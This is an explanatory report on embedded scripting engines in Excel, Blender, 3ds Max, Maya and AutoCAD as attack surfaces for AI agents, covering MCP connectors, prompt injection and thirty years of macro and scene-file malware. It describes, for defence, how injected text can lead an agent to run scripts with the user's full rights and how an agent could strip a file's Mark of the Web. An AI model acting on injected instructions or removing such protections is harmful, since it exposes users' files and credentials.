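# Embedded Scripting Engines in Desktop Applications as an Attack Surface for AI Agents

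## What embedded scripting engines are and how AI agents reach them

An embedded scripting engine is an interpreter (a program that reads and runs code) built into another application to run scripts that automate it. Microsoft Excel has one for Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), and Blender, a free 3D modelling and animation program, has one for Python. AutoCAD, SolidWorks and CorelDraw all include some form of VBA, and the 3D program 3ds Max has its own language, MaxScript. People have used these engines for decades to automate repetitive work. AI agents now write scripts and run them in the same engines, and a script in Excel or Blender can usually do much more than edit a spreadsheet or a scene.

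### Why applications contain them

Scripts handle tasks that an application's makers didn't foresee when they designed its menus. For example, someone who receives a sales report every Monday might always delete the same empty columns, put the dates into one format and add a total. Excel can record those steps once and replay them as a macro, which is a script in an office program, usually saved inside the document. According to Microsoft's *Differences between Office Scripts and VBA macros*, Excel's recorder serves people who may not think of themselves as programmers.

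Scripts can do harmless work in Blender, such as tidying names. A scene can hold hundreds of objects, and artists rarely name them consistently. Blender's page for an AI connector shows a scene of scattered pebbles with a group named "GRP-rocks". A short script renamed the group to match the pebbles and corrected a few other labels.

Scripts also connect programs. Before Excel 5.0 introduced VBA in 1993, each Microsoft application had its own macro language, largely incompatible with the others. With VBA, one macro can run a database query in Access, analyse the result in Excel, lay it out as a table in Word and send it through Outlook. Offices came to depend on macros partly because macros could act outside the document.

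### What a script can do once it runs

When a person starts a program, the operating system creates a process for it, normally with that person's rights to open files, run programs and use the network. The interpreter runs inside the application's process, so if an Excel macro deletes a file, Windows receives the request like any other from Excel.

Microsoft writes that VBA macros have "the same security clearance as Excel" and so "full access to your desktop". The Blender manual warns that Python "does not restrict what a script can do". An undated proposal on a Blender wiki, Julianeisel's *Python Auto Run*, describes scripts that have access to the user's entire system. A script that an artist runs to rename the pebbles in a scene could also read a folder of contracts, delete it, or exfiltrate it, meaning send it to someone who should not have it.

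Microsoft also notes that VBA has no convenient way to call out to the internet. This makes internet access harder to script but does not prevent it, because VBA can call Windows functions and control other programs.

A vendor can restrict an engine more tightly, as Microsoft does with Office Scripts, a newer system based on JavaScript that Excel runs alongside VBA. Office Scripts run in a sandbox, an enforced boundary on which files, programs and network addresses a piece of code can reach. They can access the workbook but not the computer that holds it. They can contact only a limited set of web services, and they cannot use the signed-in user's credentials to act elsewhere. They run only when a user starts them or when Microsoft's automation service, Power Automate, calls them. Office Scripts cover less of Excel than VBA does, particularly on the desktop, and they require a business or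 education licence.

### How code gets into the engine

Code reaches an embedded engine in three ways: inside a project file, as an installed add-on, or live from another program.

A project file is the document that an application opens and saves, such as a workbook, a scene or a drawing. A stored script is one that is already in the project file when the user receives it. An answer on Microsoft's support forum counts storing code in the workbook among VBA's advantages, because users can share the code by sending the file. Blender scenes can contain Python in text blocks that load with the file, and in "drivers", small expressions that calculate a value such as the angle of a joint. Auto-run means that a stored script runs because someone opened the file, without a separate request. Criminals have relied on auto-run in Office files since the 1990s, and more recently in Blender files.

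Applications therefore restrict auto-run. Windows attaches a label, the Mark of the Web, to files that came from the internet, and Office can block macros in files that carry it. Blender turns auto-run off by default and, as Blender's *Scripting & Security* explains, shows a dialog that lets the user allow or ignore the scripts. Some legitimate files do not work properly until the user allows their scripts. Even with auto-run off, rendering with Freestyle, a Blender feature that draws outlines, runs scripts that control the line style. According to the manual, this is not obvious.

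An add-on, also known as a plug-in or extension, is code that a user installs to extend an application. Blender's documentation describes add-ons as a way to "encapsulate and distribute scripts". The user decides once, at installation, and the add-on is part of the program from then on.

Live code comes from another program, either while the application is open or as part of the command that starts it. Windows programs could control Office this way long before AI agents. Agents add generated scripts, which a language model writes during the task and sends to the engine, so nobody can inspect them before the task begins. Blender's auto-run setting does not protect against them either, because it applies to scripts in the scene file.

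An agent usually needs an add-on before it can send live code, and that code can then leave something permanent behind. For example, Anthropic's *Claude for Creative Work* (2026) advertises that Claude can add new tools to Blender's interface through the Blender connector. One example request on Blender's page ends with a new text block in the scene that explains how the pebbles are scattered. Blender also keeps stored scripts in text blocks, so a file that an agent has handled deserves the same caution as one from a stranger.

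### Agents, MCP and prompt injection

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. A program called the client sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name and a description. The model outputs a tool's name and inputs. The client has the tool run and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The loop repeats until the model outputs a final answer. The model only produces text, so every effect on the computer comes from software that acts on that text.

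A connector is software that lets an agent operate an application. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Maxon's *Cinema 4D MCP Server* defines as an open standard that lets AI assistants connect to software and use its tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Adobe Previews Local AI Agents for Four Creative Cloud Apps* (2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools in the standard's format, and any client that follows the standard can use them, whichever company's model it uses. *MCP Security Exposed*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks, distinguishes two arrangements. A local server runs on the same machine as the client and exchanges data with it directly, while a remote server communicates over the web. The local arrangement matters most for desktop applications because a local server normally runs with the user's own rights.

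Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads text that the user did not write and the model treats it as instructions. This can happen because the user's request and the contents of a spreadsheet both reach the model as text, and the model may act on either. The result may be a bad answer if the agent can only write answers, but an agent with a connector to a scripting engine may output a script that runs with access to everything the user's account can reach.

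### One request, from the user to Blender and back

Blender has no built-in way to connect to a language model. Blender Lab, the Blender project's home for experimental work, publishes an official MCP server. According to Blender, using it requires Blender 5.1 or newer, an add-on, a language model client, and the server itself. The official server is separate from the community-made connectors, some of which have very similar names.

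The Japanese IT company Classmethod tried the official version in the week of its launch. For Classmethod's *The story of a Blender connector being added to Claude* (2026), the tester used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a scene of five cubes and three spheres on a floor. The tester then pushed one cube down until the floor hid it, and had the agent find the fault. The request travelled like this:

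1. The user types the request into Claude Code, which is the client. Claude Code sends it to the model along with descriptions of the Blender tools.
2. The model outputs a call to a tool that summarises the objects in the scene. Claude Code passes the call to the MCP server, a separate Python program that it has started on the same machine.
3. The MCP server opens a connection to the add-on, which runs inside Blender and listens for requests from that machine.
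4. The add-on hands the request to Blender's Python interpreter, which runs it inside Blender's own process.
5. The result returns through the add-on and the MCP server to Claude Code, which adds it to the model's text. It shows four cubes at a height of 0.5 and one, Cube_03, at −1.5.
6. The model outputs a second call, to a tool that runs whatever Python it receives. The code is a single line that sets the height of Cube_03 to 0.5. It takes the same path, and the cube reappears.

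Requests from the summary tool and from the tool that runs arbitrary Python are hard to tell apart once they reach Blender, although the summary tool looks much safer. An independent developer who wrote another client for the same add-on explains in Glama's *blender-lab-mcp-client* that the add-on has no set of named commands and executes whatever Python it is sent. Even a request to list objects therefore arrives as code. Any distinction between reading a scene and changing a disk has to come from the MCP server or the client, before the code reaches Blender. The independent client also shows that the official MCP server is not the only program that can send code to the add-on.

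Blender's own security warning says the server will execute code from the model "without any guards in place to protect your data" from being removed or sent to a remote location. It recommends using a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own disk that runs inside the real one) or a system without access to sensitive information. Because the warning comes from the product's own developer, it is strong evidence that safeguards are missing, though it doesn't show how often anything goes wrong. Nothing in the application limits the script, so any limit has to come from outside Blender. The script can still reach anything the user copies into the virtual machine.

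Classmethod's tester judged that the launch had brought official backing and easier setup more than new abilities, because community connectors could already control Blender from Claude. The connector itself now installs with one click in the Claude Desktop application. Anthropic's directory entry, *Blender* (2026), presents it as a way to read documentation and "explore and understand complex setups", and refers users to Blender's site for the add-on. This description is accurate but incomplete, and someone who read only the entry might mistake the connector for a help system.

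### What "connector" can mean

Some connectors really are close to a help system. The list that Anthropic published on 28 April 2026 put very different things under one word:

| Connector | What it offers, by Anthropic's description |
|---|---|
| Ableton (music software) | Answers grounded in the official documentation for Live and Push |
| Splice (sound library) | Search of a catalogue of royalty-free samples |
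| SketchUp (3D modelling) | A starting model from a description, which the user then opens in SketchUp |
| Adobe | More than 50 tools across Creative Cloud applications |
| Affinity (design software) | Batch image changes, layer renaming and export; new features generated inside the application |
| Autodesk Fusion (engineering design) | Creating and modifying 3D models |
| Resolume (live visuals) | Control of the software during a performance |
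| Blender | A natural-language interface to the Python API |

An application programming interface (API) is the set of commands that a program makes available to code. The likely harm from the Ableton connector is a wrong answer about a synthesiser, while the Fusion connector could spoil a 3D model. The Blender connector can reach every file the user can, because Blender's Python API comes with all of Python.

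Only Blender's entry mentions a programming interface, but one-line descriptions are weak evidence that the other connectors lack one. Affinity's connector "generates custom features directly in the app", which sounds like generated code, but the announcement does not explain where that code runs or what confines it. Anyone approving a connector needs to know whether any of its tools accepts arbitrary code, and they can't tell that from the product's name.

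### What has changed since April 2026

Ableton has opened Live further to scripts. Its *Extensions SDK* introduces a JavaScript toolkit for building custom tools inside Live, in public beta with version 12.4.5 of the Suite edition. Other developers could connect an agent to this toolkit, but there is no public sign that the Claude connector has moved beyond documentation. Live 13 followed in public beta in November, and the music journalist Peter Kirn noted with some relief in *Ableton Live 13 hands-on* (2026) that there was "no mention of AI".

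Agents have gained more access elsewhere. *Max Ultra MCP puts AI agents inside 3ds Max* (Beier, September 2026) describes a connector that lets AI assistants use MaxScript and control the view and rendering in a live scene. Adobe's existing tools work from within chatbots. At its November conference, the company previewed local MCP integrations that will let users work in Creative Cloud from third-party agents (Adobe, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the integrations involve four applications and that a private beta is planned for early 2027. After interviewing Adobe's technology chief, Guyot (2026) judged in *« Vous restez notre client »* that several questions remained open.

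Version 2026.4 of Cinema 4D, Maxon's 3D program, has a built-in MCP server with more protection than Blender's. The server is off until the user turns it on, and other machines on the network can connect only after a separate opt-in. Stout's *Cinema 4D MCP server* also lists an access token, a choice of which groups of tools the assistant may use, control over Python execution, and a local log of commands. The Python control is the setting to check first, because the undo history includes the agent's changes to a scene but can't restore a file that a script has deleted elsewhere on the disk.

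These settings don't affect an agent that bypasses the connector. In *Using Blender with coding agents on macOS* (September 2026), the programmer Simon Willison described asking a coding agent to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in Blender. The agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote a Python script and ran it in Blender without an add-on or MCP server, producing the picture in 2 minutes 39 seconds. Any agent that can run commands on a computer with Blender installed can do the same, so an organisation that forbids the Blender connector still has to decide which programs its coding agents may start.

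## What thirty years of Office macro attacks show

Microsoft Office has the longest record of attacks on an embedded scripting engine. Since 1995 Microsoft has tried warnings, signatures, trusted folders, scanning and blocking based on a file's origin, and attackers have adapted to each. An agent system that asks a user to approve each generated script relies on much the same decision that Office users have faced for most of that time, often with poor results.

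### Viruses that copied themselves

Concept, the first macro virus to spread through Word files, appeared in 1995. Ducklin (2022) explains in *That didn't last!* that the virus got its name because it was little more than a proof of concept, and that Microsoft insisted on calling it a "prank macro".

Macro viruses of that period relied on two features of Word. Word automatically ran macros with certain names, for instance when someone opened the document, and it kept a global template whose macros applied to every document. An infected document could copy its macros into the template, and from there they could copy themselves into each clean document the user opened. Users then spread the virus through the files they routinely sent to colleagues. By 1998 there were more than 1,000 variants for Word and other products, according to CERT/CC (1999), a US centre that coordinates responses to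 security incidents.

Melissa spread much faster. The first confirmed reports came in on Friday 26 March 1999, and by Monday the virus had reached more than 100,000 computers. According to CERT/CC (1999), once someone opened an infected document with macros enabled, the virus lowered Word's macro security settings so that the user would get no notice the next time. It then emailed itself to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book the user could read. One site received 32,000 copies within 45 minutes, and some sites took their mail systems offline. Gutfleisch, Peiffer and colleagues (2021), in *Microsoft Office Macro Warnings*, put the eventual total at more than a million computers and the cost at nearly half a billion dollars.

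Melissa used VBA's ordinary ability to control Outlook and did not need a flaw in Word. Microsoft intended the security settings to restrict macros, but a running macro could change them. An application's own script settings are therefore weak protection once hostile code runs inside it, whether that code came from a stranger's file or from an agent.

### Warnings, signatures and trusted folders

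Microsoft later made it harder for macros in the template to copy themselves into clean files. Ducklin credits this with helping to kill off self-spreading macro viruses, but criminals could still prepare a malicious document and send it to each victim. Whether its macros ran then depended largely on a warning, which changed from version to version. Dormann (2016), in *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?*, compared the versions for CERT/CC's blog:

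| Office version | What the user saw | How the user could run the macros |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | A dialog that stated clearly that macros can harm the computer | An "Enable Macros" button in the dialog |
| 2000 to 2003 | A less informative dialog | No button for it; "OK" opened the file with macros disabled |
| 2007 | A bar above the document, leading to a dialog that explained the risk | Open the dialog, choose "Enable this content", click "OK" |
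| 2010 and 2013 | A bar above the document, with no explanation in view | One click on "Enable Content" |

Dormann considered the 2010 design a step backwards because it gave users one obvious option and no idea of the consequences. Clicking the words "Macros have been disabled" led to an explanation, but Dormann discovered this only late in writing the post. A clear warning had not been enough either, since Melissa spread despite the one in Office 97.

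Office could also allow some macros without asking. A digital signature lets it check who published a macro and whether the code has changed since it was signed. Gutfleisch and colleagues report that Office 2000 disabled unsigned macros automatically, so most users could not run them. Office 2007 replaced this default with a notification that again let users choose.

A signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show that the macro is safe. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* warns that once a device trusts a publisher, Office runs every macro validly signed with the same certificate, and that the trust applies across Windows. Dormann adds that attackers may be able to obtain trusted signing keys.

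A Trusted Location is a folder whose files Office opens with macros enabled, regardless of other macro settings. Office also turns off Protected View, its restricted mode for risky files, in these folders. Dormann recommended Trusted Locations only as a last resort, although an organisation can still reduce its exposure by confining its macro files to one. Microsoft advises organisations to use them sparingly and to control who can save files there. That control should cover agents too, because a workbook that an agent downloads into a Trusted Location will open with its macros enabled.

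Dormann's main advice was to let fewer people run macros. If ten people in an organisation of 10,000 need them, and only in Excel, the other 9,990 should have macros disabled without notification. The ten should have macros disabled everywhere except Excel, where only signed ones should run.

### Documents that asked for a click

Macro malware nearly vanished once Office disabled macros by default, so younger researchers had little reason to learn how to analyse it. Grooten (2014), in *Macro malware on the rise again*, recalls a researcher who complained that "kids these days" didn't know how.

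Macro malware returned in 2014 in a different form. Criminals emailed documents that looked like ordinary business correspondence, with text that gave the reader a reason to enable macros and sometimes an arrow pointing at the button. Once the reader clicked it, a macro could run, and it usually downloaded the real malware. Grooten's examples are Dridex, which targeted bank customers, and TorrentLocker, a form of ransomware. Emotet also spread through macros from 2014, and US and German authorities came to rate it the most dangerous malware in the world. Roddie (2019), writing for IBM's security research group, reported that at least 22% of campaigns in April 2019 delivered malware through macros, and that the share could exceed a third.

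Gutfleisch and colleagues tested how people responded to the warning. They recruited 36 people for what they described as a performance test of an Outlook plug-in, and had them work through 14 emails as an executive assistant at a chemical company. The briefing said the company had recently had a security breach. Eight of the emails had an attachment with a macro, and four of those were phishing. None of the tasks required a macro, but 23 participants (63.9%) enabled at least one, and 17 (47.2%) enabled one in a phishing email.

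Eleven participants admitted clicking instinctively or out of habit, and about a quarter thought they had to click to continue. The researchers found no significant correlation with self-rated IT knowledge. Nobody clicked on the warning to learn more. Part of the problem was that Office displayed two yellow bars in succession for files from the internet, the first with a button for editing the document and the second with a button for running its macros. Several participants could not tell them apart.

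The researchers recruited a small, young and well-educated sample through their own contacts, so the percentages may not hold for a whole workforce. The explanation is more likely to apply broadly, and Grooten had given much the same one seven years earlier: people have to enable disabled features so often, sometimes just to print a downloaded file, that one more request does not stand out.

The one-click design also helped attackers. Users had to decide whether to run a macro without seeing what it would do, and most of their context for that decision came from a document the attacker had written.

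### Scanning macros as they run

In 2018 Microsoft added a defence that did not depend on the user. Antivirus programs could already read the macro code in a document, but criminals disguised the code to make its purpose hard to recognise. The Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), which Windows programs use to request scans from the installed antivirus, let Office submit a macro's behaviour for checking instead of its code.

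According to Microsoft, the VBA engine records a running macro's calls to Windows functions and to other programs, along with the inputs. The inputs must be readable for the calls to work, so disguising the source code does not hide them. When the macro makes a high-risk call, such as one that starts another program, Office pauses the macro and sends the record to the antivirus. If the antivirus classifies the behaviour as malicious, Office stops the macro, notifies the user and closes the session.

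By default, Office skips this scan for files in Trusted Locations, macros signed by trusted publishers and files whose macros the user has already enabled. Trusting the wrong folder, publisher or file can therefore remove two defences at once. Administrators can extend scanning to all documents, but the antivirus still has to recognise the behaviour as malicious. Microsoft's announcement gives worked examples but no detection rate. A faulty script written by an agent might delete the wrong folder without resembling any known malware.

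According to Microsoft, the criminals behind the Trickbot, Zloader and Ursnif malware turned to Excel 4.0 macros, also called XLM, after AMSI had exposed their VBA macros. XLM is an older language, from 1992, that Excel still supported and whose commands sit in ordinary cells. Microsoft extended scanning to XLM in 2021 and then began to disable the language by default, as Redmondmag's *Excel Subscriptions Getting XLM Macro Blocking by Default* (2022) reported. Microsoft's schedule ran from October 2021 for the first regular subscribers to July 2022 for organisations on the slowest update channel. Anyone assessing an application for use with an agent should identify all its interpreters, since a restriction on one may not apply to another.

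### A block based on where the file came from

The Mark of the Web, which labels files from the internet, gave Microsoft a different basis for the decision. From Office 2016, Microsoft let administrators block macros in such files, but each organisation had to turn the block on. In February 2022 the company announced that it would become the default. Under that default, Office checks a labelled file in this order:

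1. If the file is in a Trusted Location, Office runs its macros.
2. If a trusted publisher signed the macros, Office runs them.
3. If the organisation has set a policy on macros, Office follows it.
4. If the user clicked "Enable content" for that file before the change, Office still trusts the file and runs its macros.
5. Otherwise Office blocks the macros and shows a banner that has no button to enable them.

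A user who still wants the macros has to leave the document, open the file's properties in Windows and tick a box marked "Unblock".

The block removes most of what made the one-click warning easy to exploit. Windows applies the label when the file arrives, so nothing written in the document affects it. Office does not need to work out what the macro does, and the user no longer has a button to press out of habit. A criminal can still include instructions for unblocking the file, but the victim has to follow several unfamiliar steps outside Office. Gutfleisch and colleagues tested only the old warning, so the evidence that the block worked better comes mainly from how attackers responded.

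Microsoft began previewing the block on 12 April 2022 but withdrew it in early July, citing user feedback. Ducklin took this as a sign that many companies relied on macros from potentially risky sources and weren't ready to change how they worked. Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* quotes Microsoft's 20 July announcement that the rollout would resume. Microsoft said it had responded to the feedback by clarifying its documentation, for example on files in SharePoint, its document-sharing service, and on network drives. The block began reaching ordinary subscribers on 27 July and reached the slowest business update channel in January 2023. It still does not apply to Office on a Mac, on phones or on the web.

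The label is also missing from some files that came from other people. Microsoft notes that files synchronised to a computer by OneDrive, its cloud storage service, don't have the label, and neither do files that a user opens from SharePoint directly in the desktop application. For these files, Office uses its ordinary settings, which by default show the one-click warning. An agent working in a shared folder may be handling such files.

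The block offers even less protection against generated scripts, which don't come from a downloaded file and so have no label for Office to check. An agent that can run commands could also remove the label from a file, using a command Microsoft provides for that purpose.

### What Proofpoint counted

The best-known evidence on the 2022 change comes from *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the email security company Proofpoint. It compares how many campaigns used each type of attachment in October 2021 and June 2022. A campaign is a set of related malicious emails that Proofpoint's researchers have analysed by hand. Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* gives some of the underlying numbers.

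| Attachment type | October 2021 | June 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-enabled documents (VBA or Excel 4.0) | not given | not given | down about 66% |
| VBA macros alone | just under 70 campaigns | about 21 | down about 70% |
| ISO files | not given | not given | up over 150% |
| Windows shortcut (LNK) files | under 10 campaigns | just over 70 | up 1,675% |

An ISO file is a disk image that Windows can open like a disc, and a LNK file is a shortcut that can start a program. At the time, Windows put the Mark of the Web on a downloaded ISO file but not on the document inside it, so a macro could arrive without the mark. Criminals could also put a LNK file or a program in the ISO file and attack without using Office.

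The 1,675% increase is less dramatic than it sounds because the counts are small. It fits a rise from 4 campaigns to 71, the only whole numbers that match both the percentage and Computer Weekly's description. A single group's activity can shift counts this small. For example, Proofpoint attributes a March 2022 spike in Excel 4.0 macros to increased activity by the group that distributed Emotet.

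Campaigns vary in size, and counting them doesn't show how many people opened the file or how many computers the malware infected. A 66% fall in campaigns therefore doesn't necessarily mean a 66% fall in victims. The data also cover only email that one company could see and, within that, only the threats its analysts chose to examine.

The dates complicate the claim that the block caused the fall. Ordinary subscribers did not get the VBA block until 27 July 2022, after the study period ended. Excel 4.0 macros were already off by default for some users, but the drop in VBA macros mostly came before the block. Sherrod DeGrippo, Proofpoint's vice-president for threat research, told Computer Weekly that attackers started looking for alternatives when Microsoft made its announcements, and that the July rollback made no notable difference. At least ten of the groups that Proofpoint tracks took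 up LNK files after February 2022, the month of the VBA announcement, which supports her account.

Other causes probably contributed. Mello (2022), in *Attacks using Office macros decline in wake of Microsoft action*, quotes Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary, who said that attackers had been diversifying for years and suggested a "confluence of factors", including closer scrutiny of macros across the industry. Proofpoint's figures are good evidence that criminals abandoned macros around the time of the announcements, but weaker evidence of how much the block achieved, because there is no comparison group to separate its effect from that of other causes.

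The change lasted. Computer Weekly (2023) reported, again from Proofpoint's data, that macros had barely appeared in any campaign nearly six months into 2023.

Criminals kept sending malware in other file types, though. Campaigns using container files such as ISO, together with LNK files, rose by nearly 175% over the original study period, more than VBA campaigns fell. The Irish National Cyber Security Centre's *TTP Advisory* (2022) describes the same shift towards disk images and shortcuts, along with web-page attachments and replies inserted into hijacked email conversations. Criminals have since also used scripts in 3D scene files, which Office's defences do not cover.

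Microsoft's default block on macros in files from the internet may still have made crime less convenient. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes criminals trying one delivery method after another and copying whichever seemed to work, without any single technique replacing macros.

### How common macro malware is now

Figures from 2026 suggest that macro malware is a small part of malicious email, but they don't separate macros from other malware. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) covers about 7.6 billion phishing threats detected between April and June. Among attacks that carried a malicious file or similar payload, 94–96% each month aimed to steal passwords and 4–6% delivered malware. Microsoft describes the low malware share as a continuation of a long-term decline.

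Word files made up 9% of the payloads, and many of them probably contained no macro. By June, Word attachments appeared in 40% of QR code attacks, in which the victim scans a code that leads to a phishing page.

Microsoft put payloads at 13% of email threats in February and March 2026. If that share stayed the same in the second quarter, emails that delivered malware this way made up less than 1% of all threats, or roughly 40 to 60 million messages in three months. An unknown fraction of those used macros.

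The Russian study *Каждый четвертый вредоносный файл в корпоративных сетях — документ Word или Excel* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Office documents made up 26% of the files used to deliver malware in corporate network traffic that the security company Positive Technologies had monitored since autumn 2025. This is consistent with Microsoft's 9%, because Microsoft's total also includes the far more numerous files that steal passwords. The 26% covers documents that used external templates, embedded objects or software flaws as well as macros. In one attack on Russian organisations in February 2026, criminals exploited a flaw in how Office handles embedded objects, and the victim only had to open the file.

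Neither set of figures covers attacks on AI assistants in Office, and those attacks can work through plain text. Both sets also come from a period when Office on Windows blocks macros in files from the internet by default, so they are a poor guide to the risk for an organisation that switches the block off, or sets up a broad Trusted Location, to let an agent work with macro files.

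## Malicious scene files and add-ons in 3D and CAD software

Many 3D and computer-aided design (CAD) programs also run stored scripts. Criminals have attacked these programs far less often than Office, but have used them to steal drawings, spy on an architectural company and collect passwords. In the cases below, the scripting engine mostly worked as intended, so updates alone would not have stopped the attacks.

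### A worm that emailed AutoCAD drawings

In 2012 the antivirus company ESET saw a sudden rise in Peru in detections of a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. According to ESET's *ACAD/Medre.A*, the worm's creators wrote it in AutoLISP, the scripting language of Autodesk's drawing program AutoCAD. Whenever the user opened a drawing, the worm tried to email the drawing to an account in China.

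AutoCAD automatically loads script files with certain names when it opens a drawing. The Medre worm used this feature by placing a hidden copy of itself in the folder of each drawing the user opened. People often send a project by compressing the whole folder, so the recipient got the worm along with the drawings. ITWriting's *Macro virus reborn* compares Medre to the Word macro viruses of the 1990s. The difference is that Medre's code sits in a file beside the drawing, so checking only the drawing would not have revealed it.

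ESET also found an infected AutoCAD template on a website and suspected that companies needed the template to do business with the site's owner, which would explain why the cases clustered in Peru and nearby countries.

ESET concluded from the email accounts the worm used that tens of thousands of drawings had leaked. Each account also held more than 100,000 error messages because the final recipient's mailbox was full, so many of the drawings may never have arrived. The Chinese internet company Tencent then blocked the accounts on its service. ESET called the case suspected industrial espionage, but its researcher Pierre-Marc Bureau cautioned in *ACAD/Medre.A* (Wong, 2012) that an account in China did not show who was operating it, and that ESET's statistics counted detections rather than infections. Autodesk told Wong that existing antivirus products recognised the malware.

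Medre relied on automatic loading that Autodesk documents, not on a bug. Even so, JVN's *AutoCAD vulnerable to arbitrary VBScript execution* (2014), an entry in a Japanese vulnerability database, classifies the way AutoCAD 2013 and earlier searched for this type of script file as a vulnerability. It lists upgrading to AutoCAD 2014 as the solution. Automatic loading can be convenient for running a colleague's scripts, but it can also be a security hole if someone else supplies the script.

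### Scripts that spread between 3ds Max scenes

Scenes in Autodesk's 3ds Max can store scripts in its MAXScript language. Several malicious scripts have spread from scene to scene this way, including CRP, ALC, ALC2, PhysXPluginMfx and MSCPROP. When an artist opens an infected scene, the script installs itself in that copy of 3ds Max. It can then copy itself into scenes the artist saves later, which infect the copies of 3ds Max that colleagues use to open them.

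3d-kstudio, which makes 3ds Max tools, lists lost lights and cameras, a broken undo function and crashes as effects of the malicious scripts. The scripts may also force an automatic save after damaging the scene, even if the user has chosen not to save.

At least one malicious MaxScript, ALC, may have begun as a clumsy attempt at copy protection. In *Potential Issues caused by third party MaxScript files*, a notice on its user forum, Autodesk wrote that ALC appeared to be copy protection for a commercial plug-in. Jon A. Bell of Autodesk repeated this in a comment on *3DS Max security tools protect users from malicious scripts* (Roberts, 2018). He thought "virus" was a bit broad and said that ALC broke scenes because its code was so bad. Whatever its purpose, artists lost lights from their scenes.

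Later members of the family look more serious in Autodesk's advisories. Autodesk (2020) warned on 9 January that ALC2 could run malicious code and cause data loss. It issued similar warnings about PhysXPluginMfx on 10 August (Autodesk, 2020) and later about MSCPROP (Autodesk, 2021). Autodesk rated all three "High" and offered a tool to find and remove each script. This remedy suggests that MAXScript was working as designed, because a bug in the interpreter would have required a fix to the interpreter.

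### Espionage through a 3ds Max plug-in

PhysXPluginMfx also appeared in a targeted attack. In *APT Hackers for Hire Used for Industrial Espionage*, a report for the security company Bitdefender, Arsene (2020) describes the victim as an international architectural and video production company that worked on billion-dollar property projects in New York, London, Australia and Oman. The attackers disguised their code as a 3ds Max plug-in and tested it beforehand against the victim's security software. Their tools collected information that included a list of recently opened files (The Hacker News, 2020).

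Bitdefender thought a group of hackers for hire was responsible, perhaps working for a competitor in the property market. The preparation suggests a capable group with a particular target, but the evidence that it was hired is thin, and nothing published identifies a client. According to Thacker (2020), in *Hackers for hire targeted 3ds Max, Bitdefender warns*, Bitdefender also found similar malware in South Korea, the United States, Japan and South Africa that contacted the same server, and took this as a sign of other victims.

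Bitdefender reported that the attackers got in through a "previously unknown vulnerability" in 3ds Max. The technique may have been unknown at the time of the attack, but Autodesk had published its advisory ten days before Bitdefender's report. "Vulnerability" may also be the wrong word, since Autodesk describes a script that runs when someone loads the scene containing it.

### Maya scripts that rewrote the startup file

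Maya, another Autodesk 3D program, runs a file called userSetup each time it starts, which lets studios load their own tools. A script that changes this file can make itself run in every later session, whichever scene the user opens. Autodesk (2020) warned in May of a malicious script that corrupted Maya's settings and spread through scene files.

Someone then wrote a script to remove it, and the cleaner spread in the same way. A reply in *How do I revert the Chinese warnings into English?*, a thread on Autodesk's forum, explains that the warnings appeared because Maya was saving the cleaner into users' files. Three years later, the security researcher Mertens found what looks like the same script, described in *Malicious Code Can Be Anywhere* (2023). It rewrote the startup file and displayed messages in Chinese, including one telling the user that it had "thoughtfully disinfected" the file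 and made a backup. Only 15 of 59 antivirus products flagged the sample.

Mertens compared the script to an Office macro, which is fair because Maya lets scenes contain Python, and the Python ran. Autodesk (2024) reported another Python script that corrupted installations, scenes and userSetup files in Maya 2022 to 2025.

### Passwords stolen through Blender files

*Morphisec Thwarts Russian-Linked StealC V2 Campaign Targeting Blender Users* (Uzan, 2025), published by the security company Morphisec in November 2025, describes a campaign that had been running for at least six months. Criminals uploaded free Blender models, including an Apollo 11 spacesuit, to CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models. The files contained a Python script with the name of a common type of rig script. A rig is the set of controls an animator uses to move a character, and a rig script draws the panel of buttons for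 it.

If auto-run was on, opening the model ran the script. The script downloaded further programs, set them to start with Windows, and installed StealC V2, an infostealer (malware that collects passwords and similar data). StealC V2 targets more than 23 browsers and 15 cryptocurrency wallets, as well as messaging, VPN and email programs. Criminals could rent it for $200 a month, so attackers did not need the skill to write it.

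Uzan's account is good evidence that criminals now use Blender files to steal passwords, but it does not show how often they succeed. He gives no number of downloads or victims, and Morphisec sells the product that he credits with stopping the attacks. His account does overturn the assumption in BlenderNation's *Vulnerabilities in Blender* (2018) that hackers were unlikely to target Blender users on a large scale because there were so few of them compared with Windows users.

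Blender again worked as designed. Titterington's *Malware hiding in a 3D model* (2025), written for the antivirus company Kaspersky, attributes the danger to the software's "very own standard features", not to vulnerabilities.

### The dispute over the word "exploit"

An exploit is normally code that takes advantage of a flaw, but Autodesk applies the word to scripts that use MAXScript and Python much as any other script would. Researchers and developers have argued over similar cases for years.

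In 2009 the security company Core Security reported that Blender files could run commands as soon as someone opened them. Its advisory said this happened "by design", but the problem still received a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. CVE Find's *CVE-2009-3850* records a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The Blender Foundation told Core that it discussed all issues openly and invited Core to post its findings.

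The argument resumed in January 2018, when Cisco Talos (2018), Cisco's security research group, published about 20 flaws in Blender. Each was a bug that could let a specially made file cause Blender to mishandle its memory and run code hidden in the file. Talos complained that a developer had called fixing them one by one "a waste of time" and compared opening a Blender file to opening a file with Python itself.

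That developer, Brecht Van Lommel, answered that he spoke only for himself. As BlenderNation reports, he thought fixing the listed bugs would not make it safe to open strangers' files in Blender or similar programs, and might give users a false sense of security. Ton Roosendaal, who led the Blender Foundation, said his team had taken the reports seriously. Blender's developers fixed the bugs that month, in version 2.79a.

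Van Lommel's point about the files was reasonable, but the Talos bugs still deserved fixing. They did not depend on Blender's scripting engine, so turning off auto-run would not have protected anyone against them. One was in the code that draws thumbnails when a user browses a folder.

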